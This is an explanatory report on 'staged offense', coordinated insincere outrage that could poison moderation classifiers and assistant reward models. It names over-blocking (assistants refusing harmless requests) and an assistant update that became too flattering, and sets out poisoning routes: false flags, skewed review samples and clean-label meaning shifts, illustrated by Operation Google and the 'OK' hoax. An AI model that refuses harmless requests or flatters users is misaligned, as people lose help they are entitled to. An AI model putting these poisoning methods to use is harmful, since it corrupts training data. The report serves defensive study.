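# Staged Offense as an Attack on Human Feedback and Moderation Training

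## How human judgments become training data, and what staged offense is

Staged offense is a coordinated pretense of being offended by a word, symbol or statement. It can affect artificial intelligence because two kinds of system learn from how people react to language. Platforms train moderation classifiers to find abusive posts, using examples that people have marked as offensive or acceptable. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. If enough people fake their reactions, the result may be over-blocking, in which a classifier starts removing harmless posts or an assistant starts refusing harmless requests.

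### What the judgments train

A moderation classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is offensive. The platform picks a threshold and may remove a post that scores above it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a Facebook or Instagram post is hate speech and a separate system that chooses the action. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, according to documentation quoted on a discussion page of Unitary, which offers similar models. Its estimate can therefore change if how readers perceive comments changes. A reply on the same page gives 0.7 as a sensible starting threshold, to be adjusted to how many false alarms and misses the user can tolerate. With any threshold,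 a word that raises the score only slightly can push a borderline post above it.

A reward model does a comparable job for assistants. It scores an answer to a prompt, and developers train it to score the answers people preferred above the ones they passed over. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A pattern that the reward model learned from a limited set of judgments can therefore shape answers that no rater saw, though it is rarely the only influence on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that the company's reward signals are meant to capture, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the result.

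### Four channels

A flag is a user's report that a post breaks a platform's rules. Practically any user can send one. For illegal content, the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to accept notices from any individual or entity. A notice should include an explanation, the exact location of the content, in most cases the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the allegation in good faith. Ordinary flags can contain much less information. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something, and describe an interface in which users must fit their concern into the platform's list of categories.

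A platform can take its training labels from reviewers' decisions instead of users' flags. On the small platform described in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020), the number of users who call a message toxic triggers a manual review, and only the editors' verdict creates a new training example. The system uses the users' votes to help predict that verdict. Meta likewise says, in a 2024 account of how it prioritizes content for review, that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. In both systems, a second person has to accept a false flag before it becomes a false label.

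Paid labels come from that second person. A label is the category, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", attached to an example for training, and the people who assign it are mostly employees or contractors. Meta's *How review teams work* describes thousands of reviewers around the world. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company that has supplied them, and reports that Meta will cut its use of such vendors. People will still set the policies and train the models, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, published the same month. An outsider cannot simply join this workforce, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds that annotation work often runs through a small number of vendors and platforms. Outsiders have also been able to contribute without joining it. Google's *Perspective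 Comment Analyzer API* let outside users of the classifier submit corrected scores to improve it, but Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

The meaning of a label depends on the question the rater was asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts prompts such as "Which best fits company policy?" with ones such as "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Designers can check answers to the policy question against their own and overrule the rater. Answers to the other question serve as evidence of what a community thinks, so designers have reason to heed even those they disagree with, and Coyne argues that they should not expect raters to agree with one another. Staged offense therefore seems to have more opportunity to influence a system that asks about people's reactions than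 one that asks about a written rule.

In a preference comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that most methods of training on human preferences take only that choice as input. The rater's reason is not recorded, so rejecting an answer because it contains a particular word produces the same data as rejecting it because it is long-winded. Developers usually use the comparisons to train a reward model, although some newer methods train the assistant on them directly.

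The raters are again mostly paid. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. The annotators also marked whether each response was a false refusal, a direct check on over-blocking. Some research projects use no human raters at this stage. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model picks the better answer.

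Anyone who uses a product can press its thumbs-up, thumbs-down and heart buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on heart reactions. Each record held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and whether the user had left a heart; no reaction counted as a negative. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". In later training, the reward model's score had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Nie and colleagues also kept button data in a supporting role because it stayed noisy after heavy filtering. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional signal in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew because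 the model had become too flattering. In these examples, at least, the feedback channels that are easiest for strangers to use have the least direct influence on the model.

### Staged offense as data poisoning

In security research, data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. Staged offense is a form of data poisoning because the participants use only the forms and buttons the developer provides.

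Many of the attacks in that review plant a trigger, such as the odd string "cf", and teach the model to misbehave when the string appears. But an attacker can also select examples by keyword and change only their labels, leaving the text as it is. Staged offense against a word resembles this variant. The texts are ordinary sentences that ordinary people wrote, so a search for strange inputs would find nothing. Only the judgments attached to them are false. The useful measure of the attack's size is therefore the share of examples containing the word that are poisoned. For a rare word, that share could be large even when the campaign controls a tiny fraction of the whole dataset.

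### Four conditions

A working definition needs to separate this attack from several things that look like it. Staged offense occurs when:

1. several people coordinate their reactions, while the system treats those reactions as independent;
2. the participants are insincere, in that they report an offense they do not feel;
3. the target is innocuous in ordinary use, meaning that most people who meet it outside the campaign, including members of any group it supposedly insults, do not take it as an insult;
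4. some channel records the reaction in a form that can reach a training set.

Without the last condition there may be a hoax, but there is no attack on a model.

Agreement among raters doesn't prove coordination, because raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may lean the same way without having arranged it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats this possibility as a plausible hypothesis, not a proven mechanism. Insincerity also differs from having no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any view, or make one up on the spot. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Honest data is therefore an unreliable baseline for detecting dishonest data. A disciplined campaigner might even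 look better than a bored rater, because the campaigner's answers would be consistent.

Organized protest can be sincere. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study of Taylor Swift fans who reported pornographic deepfakes of the singer on X because they felt a strong responsibility to protect her. A burst of such reports could look much like an attack in a log of flags. But the fans meant what they reported, and the images were plainly not innocuous, so the case fails two of the conditions for staged offense. A defense that penalized acting together would also penalize these fans.

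A group that is sincerely offended by something others find harmless is a harder case, because the third condition may appear to hold. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had experienced harassment themselves. These reactions are real, and a classifier that ignored them would be worse. Such a group falls outside the definition only because it is sincere, and no channel records sincerity. The same difficulty arises under the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to stop processing, for a reasonable period and after a warning, notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.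 When deciding whether to do so, platforms must consider the sender's intention, but only "where it is possible to identify it".

Coded slurs are not staged offense, because people who swap a slur for an everyday word to get past a filter are using the word to insult someone, whereas staged offense consists in complaining about the word. They also want the filter to block less. The word is no longer innocuous in their posts, so a classifier that learns the code labels those posts correctly but misjudges everyone else's ordinary uses of the word. Operation Google, a 2016 campaign in which forum users replaced slurs with the names of technology companies, is close to the border between the two. Meta says that its newer systems can understand "rapidly changing and regionally-specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". Learning codes quickly helps against real ones, but might also let a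 staged one take hold sooner.

Some false reports are meant only to silence one person. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) lists personal vendettas and coordinated attempts to get a post sanctioned among the reasons people flag, alongside actual rule-breaking. Zhang and colleagues mention fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly organized to report criticism of their idols on Weibo. Such reports can be coordinated, insincere and recorded, but they target a speaker, and the people who file them hardly care how the posts are worded. The definition of staged offense therefore excludes this kind of mass reporting, even though it may put bad labels into the training data as a by-product when reviewers uphold the reports.

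### Three ways the attack can work

The most obvious way is to record false judgments. Participants press the button, choose the category or pick the answer that suits the campaign, and the model is trained on those records as if they were sincere. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, give an example of data poisoning in which non-toxic speech is made to count as toxic. In their design workshops, moderators of online communities liked the idea of correcting a toxicity model but worried that bad actors would feed it bad data. The moderator they quote feared the reverse error, that communities would mark hateful speech as "not hateful". The moderators know the work, but they were describing a risk they feared rather than something that had happened.

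A campaign can also skew the training data by changing which items get judged, even if every label is correct. Suppose one in a hundred posts containing some word is abusive. If reports bring reviewers mostly the abusive ones, half of the reviewed examples might be abusive, and a classifier trained on them could overestimate how strongly the word indicates abuse. Reporting can also backfire. If it brings in harmless posts and reviewers clear them, those labels become new evidence that the word is harmless.

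How much flags can skew the sample depends on how the review queue is ordered. Meta says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content reported by people, and that it now ranks posts by severity, how fast they spread and how likely they are to break the rules. This should reduce the influence of flags, although a big enough quarrel about a word may still get reviewed because it spreads fast. For assistants, Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts and let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations they selected. They did this for balance, but such limits would also make the sample harder to flood.

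The last way is to change what a word or symbol means to sincere people. If a campaign persuades onlookers that a symbol is hateful, some will avoid it, some will take offense when they see it, and raters who have never heard of the campaign will honestly label it offensive. Meta says its policies evolve with social norms and language, which shows that a change of meaning can reach enforcement, though not that a staged one has. Such labels would pass the usual tests. Fendley and colleagues call a poisoned example "clean-label" when a human judge would agree with its label, as judges would after a successful campaign. A classifier built to predict how readers perceive a comment would be correct, and deleting the campaigners' own flags and ratings would not restore the old meaning.

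## Documented campaigns of staged offense

The clearest attempts to give a harmless word or symbol an offensive meaning came from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In 2016, some of its users tried to turn "Google" into a slur. In 2017, others spread the claim that the "OK" hand sign was a white-power symbol. Two controversies in 2025, over a Taylor Swift album and the logo of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, are more doubtful cases. Analytics firms concluded that fake or automated accounts had inflated both, but many real people took part, and the firms published little about their methods.

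### Operation Google

Operation Google was a protest against Conversation AI, a set of tools that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw was developing to detect abusive language. On September 22, 2016, a user of /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, urged others to write "Google" in place of a slur for black people and "Skype" in place of one for Jews. At least initially, these users wanted everyone to notice the code, according to Couts in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, whereas people who use coded slurs usually want the code to stay hidden. If the AI learned to connect the code words with the slurs, Google would censor its own name.

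Under the plan, honest raters would correctly label the hateful sentences as hateful, and no one would need to file a false report or give a false label. The damage would come afterwards, if the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

The British magazine New Statesman found users on the board who doubted the plan because they expected the AI to tell from context whether "Google" was an insult. Some of them instead aimed to make the word a real racist slur as revenge on the company. One advised others to use it casually, as if it were already established. Other users doubted that ordinary people would ever join in, or objected that replacing slurs was self-censorship. However, Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, noted that some posters cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as proof that racists could manipulate an AI.

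Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) happened to have been collecting posts from /pol/ since the end of June for *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*. On September 22 the word "google" appeared there at over five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost double. By September 26 the burst had died down, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the two original slurs did not noticeably change, so posters seem to have added the code words without giving up the slurs.

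The campaign was tiny outside 4chan. Hine and colleagues searched a 1% sample of public tweets, about 60 million, for five hashtags associated with the operation. On September 23, the busiest day, the leading hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets sampled that day, or about 500 tweets when scaled up to all of Twitter. The researchers note that this is somewhat at odds with the amount of press coverage the operation received.

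Counting hashtags would miss anyone who followed the advice to be casual and used "Google" as an insult without one. Kantrowitz did find various accounts using the code on Twitter, many of them supporting Donald Trump's presidential campaign. But "Google" was a poor choice of target because the word is so common that even several thousand abusive tweets would have made up a very small share of the examples containing it.

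Neither Hine and colleagues, who measured only the use of words, nor the journalists who covered the operation report any effect on Google's classifier. Couts predicted that there would be none, arguing that Conversation AI played no part in Google Search and was sophisticated enough to tell racist uses of "Google" from other uses. A Wired journalist's test, described in New Statesman, casts doubt on the second reason, because the tool scored the phrase "I shit you not" 98 out of 100 for personal attack. A classifier that misjudged a harmless idiom so badly was probably relying heavily on individual words, so the idea behind the operation was not absurd. However, the operation produced far too few posts, and none of these accounts explains how the posts would have entered Google's training data.

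### Operation O-KKK

The campaign against the "OK" sign, an almost pure case of staged offense, targeted people and organizations instead of software, and it had a much larger effect. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism and keeps a public database of hate symbols, traces the campaign to February 2017 in *How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017). That month, an anonymous 4chan user announced "Operation O-KKK". The user wanted members to flood social media with the claim that the gesture stood for white supremacy because the fingers trace the letters W and P. The stated hope was that left-wing people would keep condemning such things "until the rest of society ain't going anywhere near that s***".

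Members set up fake email and Twitter accounts and bombarded journalists and civil rights organizations with messages. The effort faded within days, but it resumed in late April and spread widely. Once enough people were alarmed by the gesture, people on the far right began posing for photographs with it to provoke them. When ADL updated its account in September 2018, the sign was being used by well-known white supremacists and also by mainstream Trump supporters, some of whom seemed not to know its origin. ADL still judged that most of this use was trolling.

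By 2019 at least some white supremacists were using the okay sign sincerely. In March of that year the man accused of murdering worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made the sign in court. The hoax had helped to produce real examples of the racist use it had falsely alleged, and critics who called the gesture racist could now point to them. ADL's *Okay Hand Gesture*, the entry in its symbols database, says such use lent "actual credence" to their view. The hoax may not have been the only cause, though. Before discussing the 4chan hoax, Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, mentions far-right influencers making the gesture on social media in the mid to late 2010s. If some of them did so before February 2017, when the hoax began, the hoaxers exaggerated a small existing association.

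ADL had been explaining the hoax to the public for more than two years when it added the sign to its database on September 26, 2019, as one of 36 new entries announced in *"OK" and Other Alt Right Memes and Slogans Added* (2019). Oren Segal, the director of its Center on Extremism, told the Associated Press that ADL had hesitated "because 'OK' has meant just 'OK' for so long", but that by then there was enough hateful use to justify an entry. The Times of Israel carried the report as *‘OK’ hand gesture declared a white supremacy hate symbol by watchdog*. In MPR News' *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019), Segal called the hoax "essentially successful" because actual white supremacists had adopted the symbol. Neither report gives a count of hateful uses. The evidence that people adopted the sign sincerely comes from specialists' judgment and notorious examples, not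 from word counts like those for Operation Google.

The ADL attached an unusually strong caution to the listing. According to its current entry, people still overwhelmingly use the gesture to signal approval, and nobody should assume a racist meaning without other evidence. Many people have faced false accusations since 2017 for using it in the ordinary way. Suspicion has also spread to similar-looking gestures, such as the one in the "circle game", a children's prank in which a player tricks someone into looking at a circle made with the fingers below the waist.

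The gesture's meaning shifted again in the 2020s, when an online subculture fascinated by mass killers adopted it. ADL names two attackers who posted photographs of themselves making it before their attacks, the more recent in Jakarta in November 2025. More often, members use it to show that they belong, and in their forums it often loses its white supremacist connotation. Eight years after the hoax, a moderator who sees the sign may have to decide whether it signals approval, trolling, racism or admiration for murderers.

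People remember the "OK" sign hoax because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how such hoaxes usually fare. 4chan users also tried to persuade the public that white supremacists had adopted milk and a polar bear emoji as symbols. A number of media websites accepted the milk story, which ADL counts among the more successful hoaxes. Other hoaxers wrote to ADL about the rainbow flag and the mascot of a humor website, and some 4chan users considered starting rumors about a dance move and clapping. Mark Pitcavage, an ADL researcher, advised skepticism toward anyone who presents a big new hate symbol, since real ones typically take months or years to gain acceptance.

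### The Taylor Swift album

Taylor Swift released *The Life of a Showgirl* on October 3, 2025. Within days, social media users were accusing her of signaling support for Trump's MAGA movement and for white supremacy. They called the word "savage" in one song racist and compared a necklace's lightning-bolt charms to the insignia of the Nazi SS. GUDEA, a startup that sells analysis of how stories spread online, concluded that a small network of coordinated accounts had planted and amplified the most inflammatory of these claims, presenting them as left-wing criticism. If that is right, the accounts came closer to staged offense than Operation Google did, because they pretended to be offended.

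Rolling Stone India's *Taylor Swift’s Last Album Sparked Bizarre Accusations of Nazism*, a reprint of the American magazine's exclusive, reports that GUDEA examined more than 24,000 posts by more than 18,000 accounts on 14 platforms between October 4 and 18. GUDEA found that 3.77% of the accounts drove 28% of the conversation. Suspicious activity peaked on October 6 and 7, when accounts that behaved more like bots than people produced about 35% of the posts, and again on October 13 and 14, after the necklace went on sale, when they produced about 40%.

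On those last two days, conspiracist content made up 73.9% of the conversation, regardless of who posted it. The Independent's *Taylor Swift’s album sparked accusations of Nazism* attributed the 73.9% to inauthentic accounts and conspiracist content together, which makes the network look much bigger.

If "drove" in the headline result means "posted", fewer than 700 accounts wrote nearly 7,000 posts, or about ten each, while everyone else wrote about one each. GUDEA counts an account as inauthentic if it distorts the conversation, for example by posting in automated patterns, repeating identical messages at scale or coordinating with other accounts. Accounts chosen partly for repeating themselves will write more than their share of the posts. The figure shows that the activity was concentrated, but not what the people behind it believed.

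Critics soon attacked the study. The Verge's *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*, reposted by Digitpatrox, quotes Jessica Maddox, a social media researcher at the University of Georgia, who pointed out that GUDEA published no detailed methodology and little about its sample or statistical tests. GUDEA also did not show how many posts came from each platform or give any examples. The project had begun with an employee's "gut feeling". The Needle Drop's *Horrible Taylor Swift Propaganda* likewise criticizes the company for giving almost no scientific explanation for its conclusions. Some of Swift's detractors suspected that she had paid for the study, but Rolling Stone's reporter and GUDEA's chief executive both denied that anyone had commissioned it.

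Maddox did not dismiss the finding, however. The discussion had looked suspicious to Maddox, a self-described Swift fan, because it was intense and brief and the same phrases moved almost too neatly between platforms. GUDEA's conclusions were also narrower than the headlines. It acknowledged that the vast majority of users behaved normally and classified the debate about cultural appropriation and Swift's use of African American Vernacular English as authentic. Much of this criticism came from Black women, and some people took the coverage to mean that bots had made it up. Accusations of staging can therefore do harm when they include people who meant what they wrote.

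Real people also joined in. GUDEA traced the Nazi story from 4chan through Discord, Reddit and Bluesky to X, where ordinary users started comparing Swift with Kanye West. Many of them did so to criticize the theory or put it in context, but their replies spread it further. The idea that Swift's image had become conventionally domestic also circulated outside the suspected network. An explainer in Fortune (2025), published during the argument, described users who were uneasy about the change and quoted articles in The Atlantic and The New Yorker on Swift's new happiness. Nobody has identified who ran the suspicious accounts or what they wanted.

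### The Cracker Barrel logo

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo without the figure of an old man beside a barrel. Critics called the change "woke" and demanded a boycott. PeakMetrics, which sells monitoring of online narratives, examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and flagged 44.5% as likely automated, including 49% of those calling for a boycott. It flagged about 24% of the more than two million posts from August 19 to September 5.

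PeakMetrics concluded that bots had "manufactured" the scale of the backlash, but its numbers support a more modest claim. The 44.5% figure covers every post that mentioned Cracker Barrel, including neutral and favorable ones, and the boycott posts were only slightly more likely to look automated. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* puts the number of boycott posts at about 1,000, or roughly 2% of the sample, so it is hard to see how they could have "dominated feeds", as PeakMetrics maintains. PeakMetrics' strongest evidence is that 70% of the boycott posts used identical wording and that some accounts repeated the message 10 to 20 times, although people also copy slogans. Its public summary gives neither its scoring method nor an error rate, so readers cannot tell how many humans it mistook for bots.

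Cracker Barrel hired consultants three days after the backlash began. They attributed 32% to 37% of the online criticism in the days after the announcement to fake accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025). This only roughly supports PeakMetrics' estimate, because the consultants counted criticism and PeakMetrics counted all mentions.

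Both analyses attribute most of the activity to real people. According to PeakMetrics, the earliest complaints came from accounts run by humans, and bots then amplified the existing dissatisfaction. Gizmodo adds that similar conversations were taking place on Truth Social, Gab and other platforms. On August 22, Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who thought the redesign had challenged something customers held sacred, and noted that the rival chain Steak 'n Shake had joined the mockery. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025) reported that Trump called for the old logo's return on August 26.

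Cracker Barrel restored its logo after eight days. By then it had many reasons to do so that were unrelated to bots, including the president's intervention and a share price drop of more than 10%, which Fortune (2025) reported the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Stock Tumbles and CEO Is in Hot Seat* (2025) reported that the shares were still falling in November and were down about 32% for the year.

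Reports from 2026 suggest that high bot estimates are common in different kinds of online arguments. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that, in the race for governor of Georgia, one company classified the accounts behind as many as 1 in 4 replies on X as inauthentic during periods that included debate week. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) describes research in which suspected bots drove nearly a third of the conspiratorial talk about the outages. The 24% that PeakMetrics found over the longer period looks unremarkable beside these figures, although the analysts may have used different definitions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

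People can also be too quick to attribute online activity to bots. After strikes on data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots promoting various right-wing movements had stopped posting. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

The share of bots does not measure how much of the offense is staged. Someone who truly hates a logo can use software to repeat the complaint from fake accounts. The 4chan users who started Operation O-KKK typed their own messages without meaning them. The Cracker Barrel evidence shows coordination and probably automation, but it gives little indication of whether the complaints were sincere, so the case may not fit the definition of staged offense.

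### From seeding to institutional response

The four cases share a rough sequence. A few people seed a claim about a word or symbol, others amplify it, sincere people take it up, and an institution responds. Operation Google stalled during amplification, at least outside 4chan. Operation O-KKK went through all four steps, but only after it had failed once and revived. In the Cracker Barrel case, sincere complaints came before the suspected bots. Graphika, another firm that sells this kind of analysis, offers a six-part model in *Brand Backlash Examples & Reputational Risk* and cautions that the parts "overlap, loop and restart", which fits these cases better than a strictly linear sequence.

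People can amplify a staged campaign without believing it. The press gave Operation Google more attention than Twitter users did, and Swift's defenders spread the Nazi story by arguing against it. Rolling Stone India quotes GUDEA's chief executive, Keith Presley, as saying that provoking such arguments is "part of the goal", since platforms reward posts that attract replies. A public rebuttal therefore helps spread the claim it disputes, and the people who write one usually can't see by how much.

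Sincere uptake can affect training data through the posts people write, as well as through honest raters who come to believe the rumor. A racist who adopts the symbol writes posts that really are hateful. Someone who rebuts the rumor writes a harmless post in which the symbol appears next to words such as "Nazi", and a classifier could learn that association too. The "OK" hoax clearly produced both believers and racists who adopted the sign. In the Swift case, the evidence is mostly of people arguing about the rumor.

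None of the analyses measured whether seeing the outrage changed anyone's judgment. GUDEA wrote that a planted falsehood could end up "reshaping public perception", but its published figures are counts of posts and accounts. To show that perception changed, researchers would have to ask people who had seen the outrage and similar people who had not whether the necklace or the word offended them, then compare the answers. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the rise in posts reflects a change in people's opinions or only in what they were discussing.

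ADL acted after two and a half years, once it saw enough hateful use, while Cracker Barrel acted after eight days under commercial and political pressure. Companies often cannot know where complaints about a symbol came from. In September 2026, for example, Converse apologized and removed a sneaker advertisement after critics said an image in it evoked racist symbols (ABC News, *Converse apologizes and pulls sneaker ad that critics said included racist imagery*, 2026). An apology looks the same whether or not the critics were sincere, and it gives everyone who hears of it a reason to think the image was offensive.

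No AI developer appears among the institutions that responded. Of the four campaigns, only Operation Google targeted a model. Accounts of the other three describe posts, emails and public statements, and contain no evidence that the campaigns changed a training set. Such campaigns have been observed to change a symbol's public meaning, mainly in the case of the "OK" sign. The further claim that the changed meaning then reaches a classifier through honest labels is plausible but has only been inferred.

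### When an "offensive" label is partly correct

Before the hoax of February 2017, a rater who labeled a photograph of the "OK" sign as white supremacist would almost always have been wrong. After 2019, the same label is sometimes right. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 1,000 images of the gesture come from people who mean it as a racist signal. A classifier that blocks all 1,000 makes 980 mistakes, while one trained only on images from before the hoax would probably let all 20 through. The campaign has left developers with a trade-off between blocking harmless images and missing racist ones, and restoring the old labels wouldn't remove it.

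In principle, raters can avoid this problem by judging the whole post. ADL advised in 2018 against reading the gesture as white supremacist unless the context contains other clear indicators of white supremacy. Raters can follow that advice when they see the caption, the account and the conversation. A rater who sees only a cropped photograph has to guess from the gesture's reputation, which the hoaxers changed.

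Even a correctly listed hate symbol can have uses that aren't hateful. In September 2016, ADL listed Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that extremists had taken over, as a hate symbol. Hine and colleagues found that ten of the 25 most popular images on /pol/ that summer showed Pepe, and none had an obvious link to hate. If the character was often harmless on a board notorious for racism, its presence elsewhere must be weak evidence of hate.

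A developer who ignored every complaint about an innocent-looking item would miss real abuse. ADL's *Coded Hate* describes extremists who use seemingly innocuous phrases, symbols and numbers to promote bigotry, particularly on mainstream platforms. These real codes make staged ones believable, and they also complicate testing. A classifier that has learned to block every "OK" sign will appear to have improved if the developer tests it only on posts from extremists. Its mistakes will show up only in a test that includes many ordinary photographs.

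## False reports and how they enter moderation data

Flags are the easiest judgments for strangers to contribute, and organized groups exploit them. In mass reporting, many people, or one person with many accounts, report the same post or account to get it taken down. Most mass reporting is not staged offense, but a staged-offense campaign against a word would use the same reporting forms and review queues. There is good evidence that false reports sometimes lead to removals, but much weaker evidence that they alter training data.

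### From the report button to the training set

Reddit's flagging form lists 14 categories of violation in a single step, while X's leads the user through several steps, according to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*. Zhang and colleagues describe flagging as anonymous, voluntary labor. A participant in a false-reporting campaign can choose the post, the category and the moment, and often doesn't have to explain what is hateful about a harmless word. Some forms include a text box. In the procedural fairness study, 2,936 people in the United States each tried one of 54 versions of a form, and those who had a text box felt more able to express their objection. A text box would also make false reports slightly more work and give the platform wording to compare.

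The platform then has to decide how much repeated reports of one item should count. *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023) examines posts that users reported as "false news" in June 2020. In its data for the United States, Instagram users made about 83 million such reports on only about 166,000 distinct items, or roughly 500 reports per item. The average on Facebook was about 1.2. A viral post can attract hundreds of honest reports, so a high count doesn't prove collusion. But a group can raise the count as far as its membership allows, unless the platform ignores repeats or gives less weight to accounts that often report wrongly.

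If the number of reports affects the order of the review queue, a group filing false reports can get a post reviewed sooner. If a platform hides heavily reported posts until someone has checked them, the group can get a post hidden without persuading a reviewer. Other platforms check first, as did Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site where human inspectors verified a report before deleting the content.

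A group that files false reports gives reviewers more chances to make a mistake, though it cannot decide the outcome. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, Meta responds to reports of a whole Facebook or Instagram account by looking at the profile picture, the name, a few recent posts and the account's record of violations, or "strikes" (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Strikes last a year, and Meta disables accounts that collect enough of them. One wrongly upheld report can therefore count against the account the next time someone reports it.

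After the decision, the platform may keep the post and the verdict as a training example, as Meta says it does with every reviewer decision. Etienne and Çelebi describe a feedback loop for misinformation, in which fact-checkers' ratings train the algorithms that choose what fact-checkers see next. In such a loop, a wrong verdict could affect both what the model classifies as a violation and which posts people check afterwards. A successful appeal restores the post, but it corrects the training data only if the platform also changes the stored label.

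### What false reports have achieved

The best-documented case comes from Vietnam. In late 2021, Meta removed a network of accounts whose operators had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* says the operators relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so searching only for fake accounts would have missed much of the network.

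According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, many operators also used fake accounts to pose as their targets, then reported the real accounts as the impostors. This gave Meta false evidence as well as a large number of complaints. Nguyen Van Dai, an activist, told the broadcaster that abusers had got Facebook to suspend his account five times that year, for about a month each time.

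Meta could see its own logs, so its finding that the reports were coordinated and false is strong evidence. The evidence for the suspensions comes from Dai, and neither Gleicher nor Radio Free Asia says how many complaints succeeded. The impersonation reports were also about who owned an account, so even a wrong decision on one of them would not have trained a hate speech classifier to treat any word differently.

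The evidence from TikTok is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021) found people sharing programs that send automated reports. One maker said his program worked only on videos that broke the rules, while another said his had removed harmless videos until TikTok fixed a bug. Two academics thought the tools might work with enough upkeep. TikTok said human moderators review reported posts and mass reporting does not make removal more likely.

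Allen Polyakov, a gamer, told the newspaper that TikTok had removed videos of him playing Fortnite after false reports of nudity or sexual activity. He won most of his appeals, but only after the videos had been down for two or three days. Viewers had boasted in his live streams that they had reported him. Their boasts suggest that the reports led to the removals, though trolls might also take credit for a classifier's mistake.

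Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed creators who had been mass reported and found that the experience left them with few sources of support. Because Meisner selected people who had experienced such attacks, the interviews can show how the attacks harm creators but not how often they succeed. The 19 YouTube creators interviewed for *The Report Button is Just for Decoration* (Zhong, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported offensive content but felt they could not rely on the platform to act. The two findings are compatible, since a platform can ignore many honest reports and still uphold some false ones.

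More recent cases show plenty of wrongful enforcement but don't show that false reports caused it. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals often go to more AI. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who said they did not understand why Meta had permanently disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some blamed hackers. In the case the board was deciding, Meta had made the opposite mistake by failing to promptly review two threats against a journalist, which it removed only after she complained to Meta employees she knew.

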